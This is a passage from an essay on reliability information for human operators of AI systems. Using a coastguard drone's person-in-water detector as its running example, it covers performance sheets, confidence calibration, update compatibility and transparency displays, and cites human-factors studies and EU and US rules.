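The person who takes that extra night shift may never have seen a trial with dummies, so they need the results in a performance sheet, a short document that sets out what the system does, how often it errs, where it fails and what to do when it fails. Writing a sheet takes effort and keeping it accurate takes more, so the first question is whether people who learn such figures get better at judging when to rely on a system.

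### Experiments on disclosing reliability

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a rifle-mounted aid meant to prevent friendly fire. The rifle sends out a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If nothing answers, the target is "unknown", because it could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Twenty-four people did a simulated combat identification task with and without the aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants what it was.

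The researchers measured reliance using response bias, which is how readily a person shoots. They calculated it from how often the person shot enemies and how often they shot friends, then compared it with the best possible bias for that aid. Bryant (2009) explains the method in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of the Canadian defence project behind the experiment.

Suppose that, when the aid shows "unknown", a soldier shoots 90% of the enemies and 30% of the friends. The response bias, β, follows from those two rates:

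ln β = ½ × [z(share of friends shot)² − z(share of enemies shot)²]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, which gives 1.28 for 90% and −0.52 for 30%. β comes out at about 0.5, meaning that the soldier will shoot a target whose appearance is up to twice as typical of a friend as of an enemy. Whether that is reckless depends on the aid:

best β = (chance of a friend ÷ chance of an enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

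If both mistakes cost the same and two-thirds of "unknown" targets are enemies, the best β is 0.5 and the soldier has it right. If four-fifths are enemies, the best β is 0.25, so the soldier is under-relying on the aid. If only half are, it is 1, and the same shooting is over-reliance. (A real army would put a much higher cost on shooting a friend, which raises the best β.)

Wang and colleagues found that response bias followed the aid's reliability more closely among participants who knew how reliable it was. According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not closely related. In a second experiment, changing how the aid switched on and displayed its answer altered trust but generally not reliance. To find out whether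 its sheet works, a station should therefore watch what operators do.

The experiment is modest evidence because it had only 24 participants and used a simulated task. It also told participants an exact reliability figure that stayed accurate for the whole session, and a coastguard can't provide such a figure.

A coastguard could measure reliance in a similar way. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes comparing the evidence a person demands after an alarm with what they demand when the system is silent. An operator who needs an equally clear picture of a person before launching, whether or not the detector flagged the sector, is ignoring the detector. The wider the gap between the evidence they need in each case, the more weight they give the detector.

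Later Canadian work suggests that people who are told about a system's bias may follow it instead of correcting for it. In tests that Justin Hollands described to Motherboard in *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, participants who knew which way automatic target-detection software was biased were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. Following it may have been sensible, since they detected targets much better with the software than without it, whichever way it was biased. But an operator who learns that a detector flags too often should demand more evidence after a flag, and this result gives some reason to doubt that they will.

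The skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues also had a contrary result. Each participant received one of five briefings. The first group saw no example verdicts, the second saw two confident examples, the third saw two unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and was warned that small distortions of a picture could change the verdict. Participants then rated each verdict from 0 to 100.

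Average trust was about 73 in the warned group, compared with 67 in the group that saw no examples, although a warning might be expected to lower trust. The examples may explain part of this difference, because the warned group's trust did not differ reliably from that of the groups that saw examples without the warning. Confident and unconfident examples had much the same effect. The briefing accounted for about 3% of the variation in how well people's trust matched the AI's performance, while the particular 15 images each person happened to see accounted for about 31%.

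Nobody in this study had to accept or reject a verdict, so the results don't show whether the warning would have changed decisions. They do suggest that readers may take a frank list of weaknesses as a sign of quality. A sheet should therefore give an action for each weakness. After reading "Performance may degrade in high sea states", an operator could feel well informed but search exactly as before. "Search by eye when whitecaps cover most of the picture at night" is harder to misread.

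### Counts, ranges and the word "likely"

Doctors have had the same trouble with test results that operators have with alarms. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes how Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely a patient with a positive bowel-cancer screening test was to have cancer. They gave the physicians the prevalence (0.3%), the sensitivity (50%) and the false-alarm rate (3%). The correct answer was about 5%, but the physicians' answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Another 24 physicians received the same facts as counts of patients, and 16 answered correctly.

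Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies. For the detector on its average figures, the two wordings would be:

| Wording | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.5% of sectors hold a person. The detector flags 90% of sectors with a person and 5% of those without. |
| Natural frequencies | Of 10,000 sectors, 50 hold a person, and the detector flags 45 of those. It also flags 498 of the 9,950 empty sectors. |

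With the second wording, the reader only has to add 45 and 498 to see that 45 of 543 alarms are real, because the counts already reflect the base rate. If the writer scales each group to 100 ("90 of 100 people, 5 of 100 empty sectors"), the reader has to put the base rate back in.

In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's original 1995 experiments, students solved 16% of such problems when given probabilities and 46% when given natural frequencies. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports a larger gain among 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% could work out what a positive mammogram meant before training in natural frequencies and 87% could afterwards. The training itself presumably contributed to the larger gain.

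Pooled results are less favorable. McDowell and Jacobs combined about twenty years of studies in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, presented in 2016. In the version published the next year, natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 24%, so about three-quarters of people still answered incorrectly. A common mistake is to put the right number over the wrong total, which here would give "45 out of 10,000". In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) tested 342 students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those already good with numbers.

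The sensible approach is to do the calculation for the operator and print the result: "Of 100 alarms, about 8 are real." The experiments support this wording only indirectly, because they tested whether people could calculate the answer, which the operator doesn't have to do here. "8% of alarms are real" would probably work nearly as well. The main advantage of the count is that the writer has to say what the 100 are. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* lists confusing a test's sensitivity with its positive predictive value among the most prominent errors. A bare "90%" makes that confusion easy, but few readers would take "of 100 people in the water, it flags 90" to mean that 90 of 100 alarms are real. Keeping every count out of 100 also helps, because a hurried reader may think "1 in 25" is a larger chance than "1 in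 9".

A range can be left out when the operator would do the same thing at either end of it. On the developer's small test, the 8 real alarms in 100 could have been anywhere from 4 to 22, but the operator should zoom in before launching whether the number is 4 or 22. A night sensitivity between 46% and 88% needs its range, because the high end might justify leaving silent sectors alone and the low end would not. Writers often omit ranges for a weaker reason, which is the worry that readers will distrust the whole figure. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, and less than vague verbal statements of uncertainty did.

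Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, helped write a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant about a 65% chance, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Organisations have since defined such words, but in different ways. "Likely" means 55% to 80% in US intelligence reports and at least 66% in reports of the UN's climate panel. An operator who reads that the detector is "unlikely to miss a person" can't tell whether it misses 3 people in 100 or 30.

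### Model cards, labels and maturity scores

The model card is the best known of several kinds of summary that developers already publish. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It covers a model's intended uses, training and test data, results and ethical risks. The most useful part for an operator is the breakdown of results by group and condition. The paper's sample card, for software that detects smiles, gives error rates by age and sex with confidence intervals. Mitchell and colleagues wrote for a wide audience that included developers and policymakers, so much of a typical card is of no use during a shift.

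*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak and colleagues, 2020) proposes a one-page label for doctors and nurses, modelled on medicine labels. The example label, for a sepsis model at Duke University's hospital, gives the version number and dates, the prevalence of sepsis alongside the model's performance, and directions for use. It also warns about settings where staff should not use the model and lists circumstances in which they should stop using it altogether. The paper does not test whether clinicians make better decisions with the label.

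The Trust Calibration Maturity Model (Steinmetz et al., 2025) scores how mature the evidence for a system is on five dimensions: performance characterisation, bias and robustness measurement, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Each score applies to one system doing one task, so the same detector could score well for counting bathers and badly for night rescues.

An operator with the detector could use the three formats like this:

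| Operator's question | Model card | Model Facts label | Maturity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I use it tonight? | Partly, if the card covers night results | Yes, if the warnings cover tonight's conditions | Only whether anyone has tested it thoroughly |
| Is this alarm real? | Only if the base rate at sea matches the test | Yes, if the local figures are current | No |
| What do I do if it isn't good enough? | No | In general terms | No |
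| Is this still the version I'm using? | Yes, if someone updates it | Yes | No |

The label comes closest to a performance sheet. Maturity scores suit whoever decides whether the station should buy the detector or pay for more tests. An operator could think a high score means the detector performs well, when thorough testing may have shown that it performs badly. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) describe a related problem with a prototype that compared a score for the user's trust with one for the system's trustworthiness. The trustworthiness score started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task. They concluded that the comparison should use the evidence itself.

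### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions. These must cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, foreseeable misuse that could endanger people, and information to help users interpret the output. They must also describe the human oversight measures and any maintenance or software updates the system needs. Article 13 does not require predictive values or counts, so a provider could probably comply by stating a sensitivity of 90% and leaving the station to calculate them. The instructions go to the "deployer", meaning the organisation, which still has to get them to the person on shift.

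These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates that law to 27 July. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The high-risk list includes software for dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities, which might cover the coastguard's detector. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

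In the United States, the most detailed duties concern hospitals. A 2024 federal health department rule, HTI-1, made developers of certified patient-record software disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, uses to avoid, outside test results, and maintenance and update schedule. In December 2025 the department proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would repeal these "model card" requirements. A hospital should check the current text before relying on the list, but it can write the same 31 items into a purchase contract whatever the rule requires.

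Medical device law also gives developers of some decision-support software a reason to explain it. Congress exempted such software from regulation as a device, on conditions that include letting clinicians independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which products qualify.

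### A sheet for the detector

For its own sheet, the coastguard can replace the developer's average with the station's results. It tested 100 dummies in each of four conditions. Suppose it has also filmed 4,000 empty sectors by day, with 150 false alarms, and 4,000 on calm nights, with 400. At 1 person in 200 sectors and 100 sectors an hour, the formula for positive predictive value gives the rest. The finished sheet might look like this:

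PERSON-IN-WATER DETECTOR: PERFORMANCE SHEET 3

| | |
|---|---|
| Applies to | Software version 2.1, alarm threshold 0.60, standard drone camera |
| Issued | 1 December 2026. Do not use after 1 June 2027 |
| Purpose | Flags sectors of drone video that may hold a person in the water |
| Not for | Declaring a sector clear, counting survivors or ending a search |

| What to expect | Day, calm | Day, rough | Night, calm |
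|---|---|---|---|
| Of 100 people in the water, it misses | 3 (could be 1 to 9) | 10 (5 to 18) | 20 (13 to 29) |
| Of 100 alarms in open water, real ones | About 10 | About 10 | About 4 |
| Of 100 alarms close to the wreck, real ones | About 70 | About 70 | About 50 |
| Alarms an hour in open water | 4 | 4 | 10 |

| When | Do this |
|---|---|
| It is night and whitecaps cover most of the picture | Search by eye. The detector misses 60 people in 100 |
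| There is fog or sleet, or the lens is smeared | Search by eye. Nobody has tested the detector in these conditions |
| It flags a sector in open water | Zoom in before launching |
| It flags a sector close to the wreck | Get the crew ready while you zoom in |
| You launch on a flag | Check the age of the picture and send the crew down-current |
| It stays silent | Keep watching the video, above all at night |
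| It flags more than 10 open-water sectors in an hour by day, or 20 at night | Stop using the figures on this sheet and call the technical officer |

| | |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 100 dummies in each condition and 8,000 empty sectors, over several days and nights. Dummies do not wave or swim |
| Not measured | How often survivors drift into sectors already searched |
| Changed since sheet 2 | Separate figures for day and night |
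| Questions and surprises | Technical officer, extension 214 |

The sheet gives ranges for misses because a station might add a second observer after seeing the top of the night range. It rounds the share of real alarms instead, because that figure depends mostly on a guess at how many people are in the water, and a range would make it look more exact than it is. "Close to the wreck" means an area where about 1 sector in 10 holds a person. The search coordinator should draw this area on the map.

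### Noticing when the figures go out of date

The detector can get worse without any change to its software. Salt can cloud the lens, and the station may start searching in winter with a sheet based on summer trials. Real searches are a poor way to notice this, because the drone passes over only about one person every two hours and misses may never be discovered.

Dummies give quicker answers, but small declines take many of them to detect. The numbers below give the station an 80% chance of noticing a fall and a 5% chance of a false alert if nothing has changed:

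| Fall in sensitivity | Dummies needed |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | About 20 |
| 90% to 80% | About 70 |
| 90% to 85% | About 250 |

These figures treat the old 90% as exact, but it came from a test of only 100 dummies, so in practice the station would need more.

False alarms are much easier to monitor because empty sectors are common. If the daytime false-alarm rate doubled from 3.75% to 7.5%, the station could usually detect the change after about 200 empty sectors, or two hours of flying. Because alarms can come in bursts, the station should confirm the rise on another day before changing the sheet.

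The station can float a few dummies on every training flight and keep a running score, which statisticians call a cumulative sum chart, instead of saving up for one large test. To watch for a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70%, it adds 4 points for each miss and subtracts 1 for each dummy found, never going below zero. When the score reaches 12, it investigates. Three misses in a row are enough, as are four misses with a few successes between them. If the detector still finds 90% of dummies, this rule gives a false alert about once every 350 dummies. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the score reaches 12 after about 19 dummies on average. At ten dummies a month, the station would notice a fall that serious in about two months and get a false alert about every three years.

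The station should withdraw the sheet at once if the score reaches 12 or the alarm count stays outside its expected range, and operators should search by eye until the station knows the cause. The station also needs a new sheet whenever someone changes the software, threshold, camera or flying height, or operators discover a new condition in which the system performs badly. The sheet has an expiry date in case a change goes unnoticed. The station must take down every old copy but should file one, because anyone investigating a failed search will need to know what the operator had in front of them.

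### When a better version makes the team worse

Even an update that makes the AI more accurate can hurt a team's performance, because operators have learned the old version's faults. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) switched players to a more accurate AI partway through a game like Marvin's. Teams did worse after the switch if the new version erred where players had learned to trust the old one.

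Suppose the detector's developer offers the coastguard version 3, and the station tests both versions on 100 dummies in each condition:

| Condition | Version 2.1 finds | Version 3 finds |
|---|---|---|
| Day, calm | 97 | 98 |
| Day, rough | 90 | 72 |
| Night, calm | 80 | 90 |
| Night, rough | 40 | 88 |
| Total of 400 | 307 | 348 |

Version 3 is clearly better than version 2.1 on its own. But operators have learned to search by eye on rough nights and rely on the detector otherwise. Suppose they find 70 people in 100 by eye on rough nights. The team then finds 337 of the 400 people with version 2.1, but only 330 with version 3 if operators keep the same habits. The total falls because the new detector is better than the operators on rough nights, when they ignore it, and worse on rough days, when they rely on it.

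A sheet with the new rules fixes this. If operators can find 85 of 100 people by eye on a rough day, searching by eye on rough days and using version 3 on rough nights brings the total to 361. Operators will have to unlearn a habit, so the change should go at the top of the new sheet and be covered in a briefing before the first shift.

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a figure for how far users can carry over what they know:

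compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

On rough days, version 2.1 found 90 dummies and version 3 found 72, so compatibility there can't exceed 80%. The average doesn't show this, so the station should run both versions on the same recordings and list every dummy that only the old one found. Developers can help by penalising new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues tried this on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, and found that it could often make an update much more compatible with only a small loss of accuracy.

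A coastguard can't retrain the detector, but it can block automatic updates. It can then keep version 2.1 running until it has tested version 3, issued the new sheet and briefed every operator on the changes.

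## Showing reliability while the system is running

Even an up-to-date performance sheet gives only one figure for a whole class of alarms. On a calm day in open water, about 10 in 100 of the detector's alarms are real, but the operator can't tell from the sheet whether a particular alarm is one of them. A live indicator, such as a percentage beside each alarm, varies from one alarm to the next, so it can help the operator decide which ones to doubt.

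Suppose an indicator marks 10 of those 100 flags as strong, and 7 of the 10 turn out to be people. Of the other 90 flags, 3 are people. The overall rate is still 10 in 100, but a strong flag is right 70% of the time, so the operator has a reason to get the crew ready for it and check the other flags afterwards. If the marks are wrong, the operator will get the crew ready for debris while a person waits.

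### Checking a confidence figure before displaying it

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the observed success rate, so that outputs marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. A single output isn't enough to check this, because even a well-calibrated system will sometimes be wrong on an output marked 80%. Testers therefore collect many outputs with known answers, group them by stated confidence, and count how many in each group were right.

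Suppose the coastguard does this with 400 flags from exercises in which dummies are about as common as people would be close to a wreck:

| Average confidence shown | Flags | Real | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 32 | 32% | 23% to 42% |
| 70% | 100 | 48 | 48% | 38% to 58% |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 68% to 81% |

The confidence shown is too high in every bin. Weighted by the number of flags, the average gap between the confidence shown and the observed rate is 17.5 percentage points, which is called the expected calibration error. Flags with higher confidence are still real more often, so the station can correct the display by showing 75% instead of 90%, adjusting the other bins the same way, and then checking the new figures on fresh flags.

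A bin can hide differences between conditions, just as an overall average can. Suppose the system marked 200 flags 90%, and 88 of the 100 raised by day were real, but only 62 of the 100 raised at night were. Correcting the 90% to the combined rate of 75% would make it too low for the day shift and too high for the night shift, so the station needs a separate correction for each.

A useful indicator has to be calibrated and also separate good flags from bad ones, as the strong flags did with 70% against 3%. A display that marked every open-water flag "10%" on a calm day would be perfectly calibrated but would add nothing to the sheet.

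Most detectors already calculate a score for each output, and a designer may be tempted to put it straight on the screen. A score of 0.83 looks like an 83% chance of a person. Suppose it even meant that in the developer's test, where half the sectors held a person. At sea the base rate is different, and the odds change with it:

odds at sea = odds in the test × (odds of a person at sea ÷ odds of a person in the test)

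In the test, where half the sectors held a person, a score of 83% meant odds of about 4.9 to 1 that a person was there. In open water only 1 sector in 200 holds a person, which is odds of 1 to 199, so the same score means odds of about 0.025 to 1, or a chance of about 2.4%. Close to the wreck, where 1 sector in 10 holds a person, the score means a chance of about 35%. An operator who read the score as an 83% chance in open water would launch about forty times for each rescue.

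The formula assumes that people and waves look the same at sea as they did in the test. The station should therefore check the converted figures in bins too, before any operator sees them. (A language model that states its confidence in a sentence needs the same check.)

### Experiments with live confidence

The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), a study of 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence, updated as they flew. The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

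*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a program that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and set up the missions to match. In every 100 missions, the advice was right in 45 of the 50 marked "highly" and 30 of the 50 marked "somewhat".

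| Label on the advice | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 10.3 seconds |
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 12.0 seconds |
| No labels (the other group) | 88% | 73% | 11.3 seconds |

The students clearly used the labels, since they took longer over the doubtful advice and rejected more of it. But they also rejected more good advice when it was labelled "somewhat" and accepted more bad advice when it was labelled "highly". Overall, students with labels did no better than students without them.

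One likely reason the results differed is that the icing aid's confidence labels separated good advice from bad more clearly. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Some pilots disagreed with all low-confidence advice, which was usually correct but meant they also rejected good advice. The students couldn't benefit from doing the same, because even "somewhat confident" advice was right 60% of the time.

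The students also needed little help. In practice missions without the program, they chose correctly more than 80% of the time. With labels, they were right in about 85% of missions, and based on these averages, accepting everything marked "highly confident" would have raised that to only 86%. They had up to 25 seconds for each mission and nothing else to do. Studies of graded alarms have found benefits, but the researchers note that participants in those studies had a second task. A live percentage may likewise add little for a coastguard operator who can check every flag within two minutes, but it could help a good deal when there are more flags than the operator has time to check.

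Operators can also do worse with a live display than with no aid. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes 27 pilots who flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than those without an aid, especially if they had the command display. For the coastguard, this is a reason to show "possible person" on the screen and let the operator decide whether to launch.

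Where the system shows its confidence may also matter. An operator has to look away from the picture to read a side panel, so the coastguard should mark confidence on the flagged sector.

### Showing a robot's plan, reasons and doubts

A drone that plans its own search gives the operator more to judge than a flag. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what an operator needs to know about such a machine, which they call an agent. It has three levels, modelled on the three parts of situation awareness:

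| Level | What the display shows | Example for a search drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | Searching the eastern half of the area next |
| 2 | The reasons and constraints behind it | The current runs east, and the battery has 40 minutes left |
| 3 | The predicted outcome and its uncertainty | Should finish with 5 minutes to spare, but the wind past the headland is unknown |

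Chen and colleagues wanted operators' trust to match the agent's reliability, so a good display should lower trust in an unreliable agent. They also expected extra information to increase workload, because the operator has more to read.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with people who directed several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. Its recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight, because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, gives the results from which these figures come:

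| What the display showed | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| The plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| The plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

(The last column is an average of the other two, weighted to reflect that five of every eight recommendations were correct and three were wrong.) The reasons helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones, while the uncertainty mostly helped them reject bad ones. Neither response time nor workload went up.

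The uncertainty in this experiment was a specific statement, such as that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in an unknown way. This gives the operator something to look into, unlike a bare "62%". The coastguard could do the same by adding "strong glare in this sector" to a doubtful flag.

In other experiments in Bhaskara's review, adding one more item to the display undid the gain. In one, people guided a convoy with an agent that suggested route changes. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but this improvement disappeared when the display also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"). In another, showing predicted outcomes improved people's situation awareness, but not when the display also showed uncertainty.

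The convoy result raises a doubt about showing operators how old their information is, which the coastguard should still do. The age alone may not have told people how far to trust an hour-old report of fog. A display can calculate what the age implies. If a picture is 20 minutes old, the display could draw a circle down-current where the person is likely to be now, instead of stating the picture's age. The station would still have to test whether operators use the circle correctly.

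The evidence on these displays is mixed. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six of their group's experiments on choosing uncrewed vehicles. With the fuller display, people accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and reported less workload. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the program. The fuller display is therefore a poor choice where accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies of various kinds of transparency and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

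Trust ratings are also not enough to decide whether a display should include uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports that people trusted agents more as displays showed more information, but only up to a point, and adding uncertainty did not raise trust further. If uncertainty helps people catch wrong plans, as it did in Mercado and colleagues' study, a designer who relied only on trust ratings could remove the most useful part of the display.

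A station could limit the clutter by letting operators open the fuller display when they want it. Participants in the two new experiments by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues had this option but used it on only 41% of missions. They used it more often for missions they found difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. A station therefore shouldn't rely on operators to press a button to see an important warning when lives are at stake.

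### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Software can now also explain each output in fluent prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. In the study, 320 people used a short table of facts to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right on roughly 70% of these cases. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

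The explanations did not make people significantly more accurate. People who read the neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. Further analysis suggested that this did not improve accuracy because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared.

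The neutral explanations had this effect, so telling the software to avoid trying to persuade people would not prevent it. Newer models make fewer errors, so following them too often does less harm, but the researchers compared newer models' explanations with the ones they had used and did not expect very different results. Marusich and colleagues also cite their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's uncertainty along with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone.

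An explanation should be more useful if the operator can check it. "The shape and colour match a life jacket" would be just as true of an empty life jacket, but an enlarged picture lets the operator see whether anyone is in it. Checkable details don't guarantee that people will check them. In the vehicle experiments, the fuller display revealed when the program had not accounted for something such as rain on the route, but this didn't lead participants to reject more of its wrong advice.

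Explanations also take time to read, and the total depends on where they appear. If each takes 15 seconds, reading them on 6 flags an hour would take the operator a minute and a half. Reading them on all 100 sectors that the drone films in an hour would take 25 minutes, which the operator could have spent watching the video.

### A robot's estimate of its own chances

So far the confidence has concerned a single output. Someone about to send a robot on a whole task would like to know how likely it is to succeed before it leaves. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe a framework for this called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. The part that researchers have developed furthest, outcome assessment, works in four steps:

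1. The software simulates the task many times and gives each run a score.
2. The operator sets the lowest score that would be acceptable.
3. The software weighs the runs above that minimum against the runs below it, counting how far each one lands from it.
4. It converts the balance to a scale from −1 to 1, and the scale to a phrase.

Suppose the coastguard wants the drone to cover at least 80 sectors on one battery. The software simulates tonight's flight 100 times with different gusts of wind. In 70 runs the drone covers 90 sectors, 10 more than the minimum, and in 30 runs it covers 60, which is 20 fewer. The surpluses add up to 700 sectors and the shortfalls to 600. A simple formula puts the balance on the scale:

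score = (total surplus − total shortfall) ÷ (total surplus + total shortfall)

This gives 100 ÷ 1,300, or about 0.08. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used these phrases:

| Score | Phrase |
|---|---|
| Below −0.75 | Very bad |
| −0.75 to −0.25 | Bad |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | Fair |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Good |
| 0.75 or more | Very good |

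The drone's prospects are therefore "fair", although it meets the minimum in 70% of the simulated flights. A large shortfall counts for more than a small surplus, so the phrase is not a probability of success. The phrase also depends on the minimum. If the operator would accept 55 sectors, no simulated flight falls short, and the same drone in the same wind scores 1, or "very good". An operator who doesn't know which minimum was used could easily misjudge the flight.

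Conlon and colleagues tested the phrases on 155 people online, who had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Falling into a crater ended the task, and debris could throw the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants could steer the robot themselves, return control to it or give up at any time. Before each task, the software ran 100 simulations. A run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost 1 for each move. The researchers set the minimum at zero.

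In each task, participants saw no report, a random report, or an informed report, whose phrase came from the simulations. Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. Participants also gave up more often when they had a report, which may explain part of the drop in failures. Giving up is sensible if it saves a robot, but for a coastguard, abandoning a search can also cause harm. Participants' stated trust in the robot barely changed.

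The researchers also measured reliance directly, from who was driving:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) ÷ (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the result is 0.5. Participants drove more themselves after a "bad" or "very bad" report and left more of the driving to the robot after a "good" one. They tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate, so an inaccurate estimate would have misled them about as easily as an accurate one helped them.

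Participants still let the robot drive some of the time after poor reports, which the researchers suggest might reflect a bias towards automation. The payment scheme could also explain this. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 if they gave up, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand, so steering for 30 moves lost them as many points as giving up. Since either option would leave them with at most 2 points, letting the robot drive would earn more on average whenever its chance of success was above 40%.

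### When the estimate is wrong

Running more simulations makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't make the simulation more realistic. If none of 100 simulated flights crashes into the sea, the simulated crash rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. With no crashes in 10,000 flights, that limit drops to about 0.03%. But if the simulation doesn't include icing, neither limit applies to flights where the drone ices up.

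The experiment by Conlon and colleagues contained a mismatch of this kind. Some participants had a robot that chose its moves at random about half the time, but by the researchers' description, the simulations used the normal driving plan for every task. Even the informed reports would therefore have been too optimistic about those robots. Real robots have the same problem when a motor wears or a sensor gets dirty and nobody updates the model.

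Israelsen and colleagues treat the expected outcome as only one of five factors in a robot's competence. The others are how good its planning method is, how well its model matches the world, whether it has interpreted the task as the user intended, and how it did on past tasks. They develop detailed methods for assessing the expected outcome and the planning method, but the other three factors still pose fundamental difficulties. One of those three is how well the model matches the world, which the simulated outcomes depend on.

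Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate made before a task can also go out of date during it. If the wind rises halfway through a flight, the phrase given before launch no longer describes the drone's chances. The researchers planned to work next on robots that reassess themselves in real time.

A coastguard can check a robot's phrases much as it checks percentages. Before each training flight, it would record the phrase and the minimum, then count how often the flights given each phrase met that minimum. If "good" flights succeed no more often than "fair" ones, the phrases don't help it choose between flights. This takes many flights, so the station should start with simulations in which somebody changes the wind or weakens the battery without entering the change in the software that makes the estimate.

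### Choosing a number, a category or a picture

The best form for a live indicator depends largely on how long the operator has to use it. Categories take less effort to read than numbers, but people may not know where one category ends and the next begins, so Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft taught students what "highly" and "somewhat" meant. They also cite experiments in which people judged, with help from an aid, whether blue or orange dots were more common. People did not use the aid any better when it showed its certainty, whether as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1. Changing the form may therefore do little if the operator has no use for the information.

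For urgent decisions, Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and the predicted outcome may be enough, without the reasons. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this. The following choices for the coastguard are likewise a starting point for trials:

| Time to decide | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
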